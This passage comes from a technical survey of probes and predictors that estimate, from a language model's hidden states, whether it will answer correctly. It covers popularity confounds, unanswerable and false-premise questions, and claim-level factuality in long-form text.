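| Hidden states over the first 48 tokens | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

Once the baseline includes difficulty, the hidden states add 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), so they may add nothing. The hidden state at the end of the prompt, which is all a question-only predictor can use, raised the baseline only from 0.681 to 0.709. Adding the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised it further to 0.758, and the interval for that increase excludes zero. On this task, the start of the reasoning seems to provide information about success beyond what is in the prompt.

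Comparing two responses to the same question removes question difficulty as a factor. Among 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong response, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Bulut found no such signal on average in the first four tokens of mathematics solutions, so the extra text may matter. The probe's success was concentrated in pairs where the wrong response would state its answer sooner, which suggests that the probe detects signs of a rushed conclusion.

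Even this signal can be detected without access to the model's internals, since a word-frequency classifier using the same 48 tokens picked the right response in 75% of the pairs. The probe's result also hasn't yet transferred to another task or to a closely related model. The probe ranked the right response higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of pairs when the related model solved the logic questions, and both intervals include chance.

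## From well-known facts to obscure ones

A predictor trained on trivia questions can fail even on other trivia questions if their subjects are less famous, because it may have learned to base its predictions on how famous a question's subject is.

### Why fame predicts success

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and sorted the subjects into three bands by monthly Wikipedia page views. The model was right 52% of the time in the highest band and 5% in the lowest. On 100 statements from each of these two bands, a predictor that used only the band would have an AUROC of 0.79 on the pooled statements but 0.5 within each band.

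The effect of an entity's popularity varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) groups entities by the number of statements about them in the Wikidata database and measures recall, the share of expected facts that a model produces. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rises from 0.35 for the least popular entities to 0.47 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stays at about 0.09. A predictor that has learned how much popularity matters for one model may therefore be wrong about another.

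### When every question is obscure

Suppose a model can correctly answer 150 of 1,000 obscure questions. A predictor that relies only on how well known a question's subject is gives them all low scores and predicts failure every time. It is right on 85% of the questions but identifies none of the 150 that the model can answer.

Another predictor has some information about individual facts. It marks 150 questions as known and is right about 75 of them.

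| Predictor | Marked as known | Actually known | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fame only | 0 | 0 | 85% | 0.50 |
| Some information about each fact | 150 | 75 | 85% | 0.71 |

The two predictors have the same accuracy, because the 75 questions that the second wrongly marks as known cancel out its 75 extra successes, but only the second helps to decide which answers to trust.

### How to test for this

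A proper test would train a predictor on questions about popular subjects and apply it to questions about obscure ones, with the same types of question in both groups. It would report AUROC within narrow popularity bands, where differences in fame can contribute little to the score. Because even a narrow band contains some variation in fame, it would also include a baseline trained on the same labels using only page views. A predictor trained on obscure subjects would show how much better the transferred one could have done.

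Measuring AUROC precisely in the rare bands takes many questions. If a model answers 5% of them correctly, 1,000 questions give only 50 correct answers, and the AUROC of a predictor that does no better than chance would have a standard error of 0.04. With 200 questions, the standard error would be 0.09.

Lucky guesses are another difficulty. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked GPT-3.5 for the birthplaces of basketball players. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, and they tended to be much better-known cities than the true birthplaces. When the model was right, the true birthplace also tended to be well known, so some of the right answers were probably default guesses that happened to be correct. A predictor may detect that the model is about to guess, but it can't predict from the model's state which guesses will be right.

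No published study seems to train a predictor on popular facts and test it directly on rare ones, though existing evidence covers parts of the question.

### High scores for famous people

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked at the birth-year questions with the most extreme scores on their trivia-trained direction. Among the questions Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin scored highest, while those about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith scored lowest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth year the model missed by ten years.

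The researchers say that high-scoring errors are often off by only one or a few years. Their other example is the painter Kazimir Malevich, whose birth year the model gave as 1961 and the dataset lists as 1962. But Malevich was born in 1879, so the dataset is wrong and the model was off by 82 years.

Milne's score could reflect partial knowledge, since the model may have learned roughly when he lived. That explanation doesn't work for Malevich, whose fame more simply explains his high score. A predictor that used only fame could have produced much the same list. These examples can't show whether the direction also detects knowledge of particular dates. However, it beats the text-only baseline on birth years, which suggests that it carries information beyond the question's wording.

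### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) separated familiarity from correctness in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models who or what an entity was, using 42 famous and 42 obscure names in each of four categories, such as athletes and cities. Before the model answered, he measured how strongly its activity was concentrated in a few neurons. This measure distinguished famous names from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, even in the smallest model.

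Recognising a name did not make the answers reliable. Under strict marking, the smallest model was right on all five attempts for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest was right on all five for 19. More lenient marking raised these figures to 6 and 33. A predictor that detected only familiarity would have given high scores to many questions that the models failed.

Predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly was much harder. A probe on the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.93, but results varied with the model and the rule for marking answers, and one probe did not do significantly better than chance. Because there were only 42 famous athletes, Brzezinka treats the best result as suggestive.

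One reason for the gap is that texts can mention a person often without mentioning a particular fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between an entity's page views and models' recognition of it, based on 78 test items. But as entities become more prominent, models' knowledge of names improves much more than their knowledge of dates. Academic journals are an exception, as models know the journals' founding years better than prominence would predict, perhaps because citations contain so many names and dates. Ni and colleagues similarly found that success depends more on how often the subject and the correct answer appear together in Wikipedia than on the fame of either.

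### Errors about famous subjects

A model can also associate a famous subject with the wrong answer. Barack Obama has strong links with Chicago, so a model may name Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination is a wrong answer with little connection to the subject, such as a random city for someone the model has never read about. To distinguish the two, Cheang and colleagues block information from the subject's name and measure how much the model's prediction changes. They count an error as associated if the prediction changes more than it does for the average correct answer.

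| Page views | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

On Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods separated correct answers from unassociated hallucinations with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69 when the hallucinations were associated. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

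The subjects' fame could account for much of this difference. With equal numbers of questions from the two bands in the table, a predictor that used only the band would have an AUROC of 0.82 for separating correct answers from unassociated hallucinations, and 0.49 for separating them from associated ones. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the middle band, but it shows why a high AUROC for unassociated hallucinations is weak evidence that a detector would work when all the subjects are obscure.

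Cheang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on detection scores, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name. This affected correct answers and associated hallucinations similarly, but had much less effect on unassociated hallucinations. If a predictor responds to whether the model is recalling information about the subject, it could help with obscure questions, where nearly all errors are unassociated, but it would miss many of the errors on famous subjects.

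### Estimating knowledge from a name

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) predict how much a model knows about an entity from the entity's name alone. They put the name into the sentence "This document describes [name]" and average the hidden states at the name's last token over three layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. From this average, a probe called KEEN predicts the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly.

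The KEEN experiments used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with an average of 5.3 questions each. On held-out subjects, KEEN's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six open models, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views. This suggests that the hidden state contains much more information about a model's accuracy on a subject than the subject's fame does.

The comparison puts page views at a disadvantage, however, because it uses raw counts. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and a few famous entities have far more views than the rest. Suppose that five entities have 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 views, and a model's accuracy on them is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Page views rank the entities perfectly by accuracy, but the correlation is only 0.76. Using the logarithm of the views raises it to 1.

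Gottesman and Geva also tried a logarithmic measure. This raised the correlation with the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies from 0.37 to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. KEEN still did better for every model on the PopQA questions, but its lead is probably smaller than the main results suggest.

Changing what a model knows gives better evidence that KEEN detects more than fame. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the subject's KEEN score rose by 0.18. The subject's name and page views stayed the same, so the score of a predictor based only on them would not have changed.

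The KEEN score did not always follow accuracy. For 85 other subjects, fine-tuning reduced average accuracy from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers took the subjects' hidden states from a middle layer and bypassed most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The hidden states still contained the information, as the KEEN score indicated, but the fine-tuned model was no longer using it in its answers.

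KEEN gives every question about an entity the same score, so it can't show that a model knows where Napoleon was born but not which military academy he attended. It also tends to overestimate accuracy for the subjects a model knows least about. The random split of subjects put obscure entities in the training set along with famous ones, so the results don't show how KEEN would perform if trained only on famous ones.

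### From TriviaQA to PopQA

*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing test of transfer. Its probe is a small neural network that uses hidden states from three layers to predict whether the model can answer correctly. During training, the researchers alter the question's wording or add noise to the hidden states, and penalise the probe if its confidence rises as the changes get larger. The idea, borrowed from the mathematics of stable systems, is that small disturbances should affect a well-learned fact less than a guess.

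The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on PopQA. The predictor in the last column is the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer, which requires no training.

| Model | Probe trained on TriviaQA | Probe trained on PopQA | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.634 | 0.202 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.535 | 0.671 | 0.270 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.487 | 0.640 | 0.138 |
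| Falcon 7B | 0.397 | 0.612 | 0.151 |

Probes trained on trivia do much better than token probability, but probes trained on PopQA score another 0.09 to 0.21 higher. Luan and colleagues describe the gap between transferred and specially trained probes as modest, at 5 to 16 percentage points, but the gap for Falcon is 21 points.

AUPRC depends on the base rate, unlike AUROC within a single domain. Suppose a predictor marks as known 80% of the questions a model knows and 20% of those it doesn't. If the model knows 600 of 1,000 questions, the predictor marks 480 of them and 80 others, so its precision is 0.86. If the model knows only 150, the predictor marks 120 of them and 170 others, so its precision falls to 0.41, even though it separates known from unknown questions equally well in both cases. A random predictor's AUPRC is roughly the base rate, which is 0.60 in the first case and 0.15 in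 the second.

Only part of the fall in AUPRC for Llama 3 8B, from 0.865 on TriviaQA to 0.535 on PopQA, is therefore due to transfer. A probe trained on PopQA reaches only 0.671 there, so 0.194 of the fall remains even without transfer. The other 0.136 is a fairer estimate of the loss from transfer, because it is the difference between two probes on the same dataset.

The transferred probes seem to rank PopQA questions better than chance. Their AUPRC is 0.40 to 0.54, while the weakest untrained method for each model scores between 0.10 and 0.18. A random ranking would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the fraction of questions the model answers correctly. Unless the weakest untrained methods are worse than random, that fraction is at most 10% to 18%, depending on the model.

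It is less clear what the probes detect, because a probe could do well on PopQA just by giving higher scores to more famous subjects. Luan and colleagues don't compare their transferred probes with a page-view baseline, which would help test this, or with an ordinary probe trained on TriviaQA, which would help show whether the stability training improves transfer. PopQA already lists page views for its subjects, so calculating a page-view baseline and an AUROC for each popularity band would require no new questions.

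## Questions with no answer and questions with a false premise

A question about an obscure fact has a right answer even if the model never learned it, but other questions have no answer, for at least four reasons.

| Why there is no answer | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Are we alone in the universe? | Scientists haven't settled this |
| It is a matter of taste | Would you rather go into space or explore the deep sea? | It depends on the person |
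| Context is missing | My vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone for my dog. How much should I give her? | How much does she weigh? |
| The question assumes something false | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | He won only one |

The first two examples are adapted from a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. The third is adapted from *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues. They add questions whose answers have changed since the model's training and questions where it is unclear what the user wants, and note that the different kinds can overlap.

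### What counts as success

When a question has no answer, a grader with a list of accepted answers has nothing to compare a reply with. The grader can either mark every reply wrong, so that the label depends only on the question, or count a reply as right if it points out the problem, so that the label also depends on the model. Suppose the question is when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. If one model replies that he won only one and another replies "1935", only the second model has failed.

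Predicting whether a question has an answer is therefore different from predicting whether the model will respond well to it. A predictor of success should give the Einstein question a high score for the first model and a low score for the second. Giving every unanswerable question a low score would be a mistake if the model usually identifies the problem.

How often models detect unanswerable questions varies widely. Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, and had another language model judge whether each reply avoided a definite answer. The models did this almost every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, and almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning avoided a definite answer 24% less often,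 on average, than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

A model's accuracy on ordinary questions, such as trivia, is a poor guide to how it will respond when a question has no answer. More accurate models tended to be better at holding back on school mathematics problems with missing information, but worse at it on questions whose answers had changed since training.

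### Predictors that have seen only answerable questions

When a model fails a question in trivia training data, it is nearly always because the model doesn't know the answer. The data contain no questions that the model fails because no answer exists. The predictor can learn that unfamiliar names go with failure, but it has no examples of nonsensical questions with familiar names.

A predictor that relied on the subject's fame would score "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" about as highly as the same question without "second", even though Einstein won only one.

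A predictor that detects recall could make the same mistake. Einstein and the Nobel Prize often appear together in text, so the model may retrieve 1921, the year of his actual prize, while processing the question. Its hidden state could then resemble the state for a fact it can recall. The score would fall only if the word "second" disrupted the retrieval, or if the model detected the false premise and the predictor could pick that up. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues couldn't test this prediction because all six of their datasets contain only answerable questions.

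A predictor might give questions of taste low scores only because they look so unlike trivia, as the 2022 predictor did with story passages. In that case, a low score on "Would you rather go into space or explore the deep sea?" would not show that the predictor had detected that the question has no answer. False-premise questions are a harder test because they can look exactly like ordinary trivia.

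Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence from TruthfulQA, where P(Yes) at the last layer gave a worse-than-chance ranking. A question that invites a misconception is different from one with no answer, but the result shows that on misleading questions a model can appear more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

### What "I don't know" replies show

Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt pushed them to answer in a fixed format. These questions scored lower on the correctness direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that the direction also measures confidence, and that a model gives this reply only when its confidence is very low.

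The questions in the experiment had answers, so this doesn't show that the direction can detect unanswerable ones. When Mistral 7B gave this reply about the birth year of the German royal Victoria, it was missing a fact, which is the kind of failure the predictor was trained on.

The training labels may also have produced part of the effect, since refusals counted as wrong answers and so helped determine the direction. Suppose hidden states have two entries, with averages of (2, 0) for right answers, (0, 0) for failed attempts and (0, −10) for refusals, and refusals make up a fifth of the wrong answers. Wrong answers then average (0, −2), and the correctness direction is (2, 2). Along this direction, right answers average 1.4, failed attempts 0 and refusals −7.1. Without refusals in the training data, the direction would be (2, 0), and refusals would score the same as failed attempts. Training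 the real direction without refusals would show how much of the finding depends on including them.

Even if the direction measures confidence, that could be a disadvantage on false-premise questions, because a model that confidently invents a year for Einstein's second Nobel Prize would get a high score.

### Is spotting unanswerable questions self-knowledge?

Yin and colleagues built the SelfAware dataset to test whether models know the limits of their knowledge. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that all three annotators judged unanswerable. They added 2,337 answerable questions on similar subjects from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They count a reply as identifying a question as unanswerable if it contains something close in meaning to a standard expression of uncertainty.

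The best model, GPT-4, had an F1 of 0.75 at identifying unanswerable questions, compared with 0.85 for two human volunteers. Larger models generally did better, as did models trained to follow instructions.

Seo and colleagues argue that this task tests reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge, because the labels depend only on the questions. For example, "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled "unanswerable" for every model, no matter how much the model has learned about mountains.

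Yin and colleagues' accuracy figures support this objection. GPT-4 correctly answered only 43% of the questions labelled answerable. If it had expressed uncertainty about exactly the questions it would get wrong, it would have flagged all 1,032 unanswerable questions, but also about 1,340 answerable ones, which SelfAware counts as errors. Its F1 would have been 0.61, lower than the 0.75 it actually scored. This estimate is rough because Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 100 questions, but it shows that SelfAware can penalise a model for expressing uncertainty about questions it would get wrong.

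Yin and colleagues assume that models have the knowledge to answer these questions because the answers are in Wikipedia, which is part of the training text. This is a reasonable account of what a model could have learned, but a success predictor has to estimate what the model actually learned.

But the objection applies more to some kinds of question than to others. Recognising a question of taste takes little more than understanding it. Recognising that scientists disagree about something requires knowing the state of the science, and rejecting a question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize requires knowing how many he won. Models differ in whether they have this knowledge, even though the label is the same for all of them. In a sample of 100 unanswerable SelfAware questions, half were philosophical or completely subjective and a quarter concerned unsettled science, and the dataset has no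 category for false premises.

SelfAware therefore measures a useful ability, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can tell which facts it has stored. The evidence is even weaker when a paper reports only how often a model declines SelfAware's unanswerable questions, as *Abstain-R1* (2026) does, because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

### Detectors trained on unanswerable questions

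Other researchers have trained probes on answerable and unanswerable questions to tell the two apart. The probes' success doesn't show that a predictor trained only on right and wrong trivia answers could do the same. Most of the evidence comes from tasks where the model has to answer from a passage that may not contain the answer.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained linear probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions per dataset. The probes used the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token in three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. The table compares the probes with the models' own replies when the prompt didn't mention that a question might be unanswerable. The last column is calculated from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

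| Dataset | F1, model's replies | F1, probe | F1 from flagging every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.37–0.46 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06–0.22 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.82 |
| MuSiQue | 0.07–0.17 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.57 |

The models usually tried to answer even when their hidden states contained evidence that the passage didn't answer the question. On Natural Questions, however, 69% of the test questions are unanswerable, so the probe's high F1 is only slightly better than the score from flagging every question.

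Slobodkin and colleagues also tested each probe on the other datasets. Performance fell but stayed well above that of probes on the model's first layer, and they conclude that the probes detect something more general than the quirks of one dataset. But the first layer is a weak comparison because it represents the current token before the model has combined it with the rest of the text, so it contains almost nothing about the question. A text-only baseline that read the passage and the question would be a better control.

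They have stronger evidence that the signal affects what a model does. When they removed it from the hidden states of Flan-UL2, the F1 of the model's own replies on SQuAD fell from 0.50 to 0.31. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) presents a way to make such detectors transfer better. Much like the correctness direction, each candidate direction is the difference between the average hidden states for answerable and unanswerable questions. The method adds each candidate to the model's hidden states and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the reply "unanswerable", rather than choosing the layer by accuracy. On unfamiliar passage datasets,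 the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 7.4 points with this method, compared with 30.2 with a logistic probe.

They then tested the directions on questions without passages, using SelfAware and CREPE, a set of forum questions with false assumptions. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for each source of training data, before and after resetting the threshold for the new dataset.

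| Trained on | SelfAware, old threshold | SelfAware, new threshold | CREPE, old threshold | CREPE, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 57 | 74 | 46 | 62 |
| RepLiQA | 54 | 79 | 37 | 61 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 74 | 43 | 60 |
| MuSiQue | 46 | 71 | 36 | 59 |

With the old thresholds, the detectors hardly work on either dataset. Resetting the thresholds helps considerably but requires labelled questions from the new dataset. If these scores average the F1 for answerable and unanswerable questions, as the paper's main results do, random guessing would score about 50. The results on false premises are therefore only modestly better than chance, even though the detectors were trained on unanswerable questions.

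The better results on SelfAware may be partly due to how the dataset was built. Its unanswerable questions come from websites and its answerable ones from research datasets, so a detector could separate many of them by style. CREPE's questions come from online forums, so style would help a detector less there.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the difference between a missing answer and a missing fact. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 2 using SQuAD passages, where it was about 90% accurate, and then tried it on two sets of questions with nearly identical wording. In one set, the model had to complete a calculation such as n × t, which was unanswerable if t had no value. In the other, it had to give the age of a named actor. The name was either a real film star's or a random combination of a common first name and surname.

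The probe worked well on the equations at layer 31 but much less well at layer 20. It did badly on the actors. It had learned to detect information missing from the prompt, which helps with an undefined t but not with an unfamiliar name. A predictor trained on trivia might recognise unfamiliar names but miss undefined quantities. Heindrich and colleagues didn't test transfer in that direction.

Training the probe on different random samples of SQuAD changed the results considerably, so a single successful transfer is weak evidence. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference.

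### A test with matched pairs

A fair test of a trivia-trained predictor would compare questions that differ only in whether the premise is true. Kirichenko and colleagues did something similar for missing context by copying GSM8K problems and deleting everything before the final question. One problem, for example, was reduced to the question of how many clips Natalia sold in April and May. But a predictor could distinguish the two versions by length. Changing "48 of her friends" to "some of her friends" would remove the necessary information while barely changing the length. Trivia-trained predictors are also already close to chance on GSM8K, so factual questions would make a more informative test.

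Nobel Prizes can supply pairs of questions in which neither the name nor the prize shows which question has a false premise. The table gives the correct answer to "When did this person win this prize?"

| | Nobel Prize in Physics | Nobel Prize in Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 1921 | never |
| Ernest Rutherford | never | 1908 |

Suppose a predictor uses only fame and gives questions about Einstein 0.8 and questions about Rutherford 0.5, whichever prize they mention. The two questions in each pair then tie. If the predictor also adds 0.1 when a question mentions physics, it ranks the Einstein pair correctly and the Rutherford pair incorrectly. Either way, it gets half of the pairs right, counting ties as half. To do better, it has to use the combination of person and prize. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error for a predictor at chance would be 2.5 percentage points.

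The test should use only pairs where the model answers the true version correctly, since otherwise a low score could mean that the model lacks the fact. It also needs a text-only baseline, because a good text encoder might represent Einstein as a physicist and detect that a chemistry prize doesn't fit.

Researchers would also need to record how the model replies to the false versions. If the predictor estimates success, it should give higher scores to questions where the model corrects the false premise than to those where the model invents a year. If the predictor gives low scores to both, it may have learned to detect false premises, but it isn't predicting how well the model will respond to them.

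## From short answers to long texts

Most of the answers discussed so far had one thing to check, such as a name, a number or a program. A biography makes many claims, and some can be true while others are false. A grader therefore has to decide what counts as success, and a predictor that gives one score before the model starts writing can't show which claims will be false.

### Three labels for one biography

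Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, seven true and three false.

| Label | Value | What a score given in advance would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | The chance that the text contains no false claim |
| Share correct | 0.7 | The expected share of true claims |
| Per claim | seven 1s and three 0s | At best, the average over the claims |

The all-correct label is the same for this biography as for one with ten false claims. The label also depends heavily on length, as success on a multi-step problem does. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently of the others, 77% of its five-claim texts will be free of errors, but only 36% of its twenty-claim texts. On an equal mix of the two, a predictor that used only the length would have an AUROC of 0.71, even though every claim is equally likely to be correct.

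The share-correct label keeps more information. *FactCorrector* (2026) calls it factual precision and defines it as the fraction of a text's claims that a reference source supports. A model can raise its precision by writing less, so the paper also defines recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. With K = 10, the biography above has a precision and a recall of 0.7. A biography with two claims, both true, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2.

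AUROC needs a yes-or-no outcome, so it applies to a share only if someone chooses a cut-off. *Embedding Trust* (2025) instead measures how much of the variation in factuality a score explains (R²).

The per-claim label is the most detailed. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model state a confidence for each claim, which can then be compared with whether that claim is true. A predictor that scores the whole text in advance can't distinguish true claims from false ones, because every claim gets the same score. A score of 0.7 for the biography exactly matches its share of true claims, but all 21 pairs of one true and one false claim are tied, so the AUROC within the text is 0.5.

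### Errors that spread through a text

The claims in a text also depend on one another. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) points out that whether a sentence is factual depends on the sentences before it, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes how unreliable reasoning steps can carry errors into the final answer. For example, a model that confuses a chemist with a footballer of the same name may get every later claim wrong.

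How the average share of true claims relates to the share of error-free texts depends on whether errors occur together. Suppose a model writes texts of ten claims each. If it confuses its subject with someone else in 30% of texts and gets every claim in those texts wrong, but gets every claim in the others right, the average share of true claims is 0.7 and 70% of the texts are free of errors. If each claim instead had an independent 70% chance of being right, the average share would still be 0.7, but only 3% of the texts would be free of errors. A predictor trained on one label can therefore be badly calibrated for the other.

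A model can also become more confident after a mistake. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a request to explain Obama is followed by a deliberately wrong reply, "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". Llama 3 8B gives "Harry Potter" a probability near zero, but once those words are in the text, it is almost certain of the rest of the title. A question-only predictor isn't affected by this rise in confidence, but it also can't detect the mistake.

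### A predictor for whole explanations

Seo and colleagues tested question-only predictors on long answers with a dataset they call Explain. Each prompt asks for an explanation of one subject, such as Simone Biles or the Battle of Gettysburg. A language model marks the answer "True" only if it finds no factual error, so this is the all-correct label. Llama 3 8B's answers are marked "True" on 32% of the prompts.

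Explain takes its subjects from Mintaka, the set of short-answer questions, and splits the domains the same way. In the harder test, the predictor is trained on books, films, music and sport, then tested on prompts about history, geography, politics and video games. The Mintaka rows leave out yes-or-no and numerical questions. As before, the last column subtracts the AUROC of a predictor that uses only the question's text.

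| Dataset | Test domains | Hidden states | Question text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain (long answers) | Same as in training | 0.8468 | 0.6940 | 0.1528 |
| Explain (long answers) | New | 0.6855 | 0.6189 | 0.0666 |
| Mintaka (short answers) | Same as in training | 0.7570 | 0.6406 | 0.1164 |
| Mintaka (short answers) | New | 0.7279 | 0.6162 | 0.1117 |

On Explain, the hidden-state predictor loses nearly half its advantage over chance when the domains change, and its lead over the text baseline falls by more than half. Llama 3 70B shows the same pattern, with the lead falling from 0.1600 to 0.0887. On ParaRel, however, changing domains roughly doubled the 8B predictor's lead.

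The contrast with ParaRel is smaller than it looks. The memory signal weakens on both datasets under the earlier calculation, which treats the text and the model's memory as independent signals. Its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.65 on Explain, a larger fall than on ParaRel, but only from 0.72 to 0.70 on Mintaka.

Mintaka is the better comparison because its subjects and domains match those of Explain. The small loss on Mintaka suggests that the new domains alone don't account for the large loss on Explain. But the two datasets differ in their prompts as well as in answer length. Mintaka's questions ask for particular facts, while Explain's prompts are identical except for the subject's name.

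One possible reason for the loss is that the predictor learned how much the model tends to write about each kind of subject. A longer explanation has more chances to contain an error, and what the predictor learned about answer length for films might not apply to battles. Reporting the results separately for short and long explanations would help test this.

The one-word confidence score beat the hidden states on ParaRel's new domains, but it doesn't help here. For the 8B model, its AUROC on Explain is 0.63 in the same domains and 0.62 in new ones. A model may assign high confidence to "gymnast" as the best single word for Simone Biles and still get the date of a championship wrong. Seo and colleagues urge great caution in interpreting such results for long answers, and suggest that predicting errors in them will take more than the model's internal state.

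A label that records the share of correct claims may be easier to predict than one that requires every claim to be correct. KEEN scores, which use only a subject's name, tracked the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies fairly well. That result can't be compared directly with an AUROC on Explain, but it suggests that an all-correct label may make a predictor look less informative than it is.

### From benchmark questions to open-ended text

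Srey and colleagues tested whether probes trained on short benchmark answers can judge individual claims in longer text. They trained linear probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from their seven benchmarks. Three open models then wrote texts of up to 512 tokens about people, artworks, books, cities and other subjects. One language model split the texts into claims, and another labelled each claim true or false.

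These probes are again judges rather than question-only predictors. The table shows their average AUROC over eight domains, each with 50 subjects. For comparison, it includes a probe trained on 256 claims from a separate set of biographies, and the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which needs no training.

| Method | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
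| Internal Variance, trained on benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Best of the methods trained on benchmarks | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Last hidden state, trained on biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The last hidden state is one of the best inputs on familiar benchmarks, but it is only slightly better than chance on open-ended text. Training on long text doesn't solve the problem, since the probe trained on biography claims does little better in the other domains.

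Srey and colleagues conclude that the more compact inputs keep a useful signal, and recommend starting with probes trained on benchmarks when there are no labels for the new kind of text. The table gives little reason to prefer these probes to entropy. Internal Variance already includes entropy, yet the probe does no better than entropy alone for any of the three models. What the probe learned from the benchmarks may therefore contribute little to its success on open-ended text.

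The AUROCs are also little evidence of whether a probe can find the false claims within one text. AUROC compares each true claim with each false one, and with 50 texts of similar length and accuracy in a domain, only about 2% of these pairs come from the same text. A probe could do fairly well by giving higher scores to all claims about subjects the model knows well, which a question-only predictor could also do. A baseline given only the subject's name would show how much of the signal is available before the model writes anything.

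Labelling was another difficulty. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite marked every claim as true in a sample of 104 claims about books, so the researchers used GPT-5.4-Mini for the final labels. GPT-5.4-Mini had reference text to check claims against only for the separate set of biographies. Some domains also had few false claims. Gemma's texts about books contained only about 29 out of 637, so its AUROC there is imprecise.

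### Detecting invented names and dates as they appear

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents probes trained to score every token as the model writes it. The probes detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a definite place in the text, whereas a claim may be spread over a sentence. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label the entities in the training texts. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, so in "born in 2002" the probe can respond to the last two digits alone.

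Such a detector can flag a suspicious date halfway through a biography, but only after the model has written the date, so it does not predict in advance whether the model will succeed.

The transfer results are still relevant because the researchers trained the same kind of linear probe on short and on long answers from Llama 3.1 8B. On short TriviaQA answers, probes trained only on long texts came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short answers. On long texts, probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long texts, however many short answers they learned from.

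Obeso and colleagues conclude that the training data should include long texts. The asymmetry may arise because long texts contain many kinds of entity in many contexts, while a trivia answer provides just one. This would fit the earlier finding that varied questions produce a more transferable correctness direction. But the long and short datasets also cover different topics, so length may not be the only cause.

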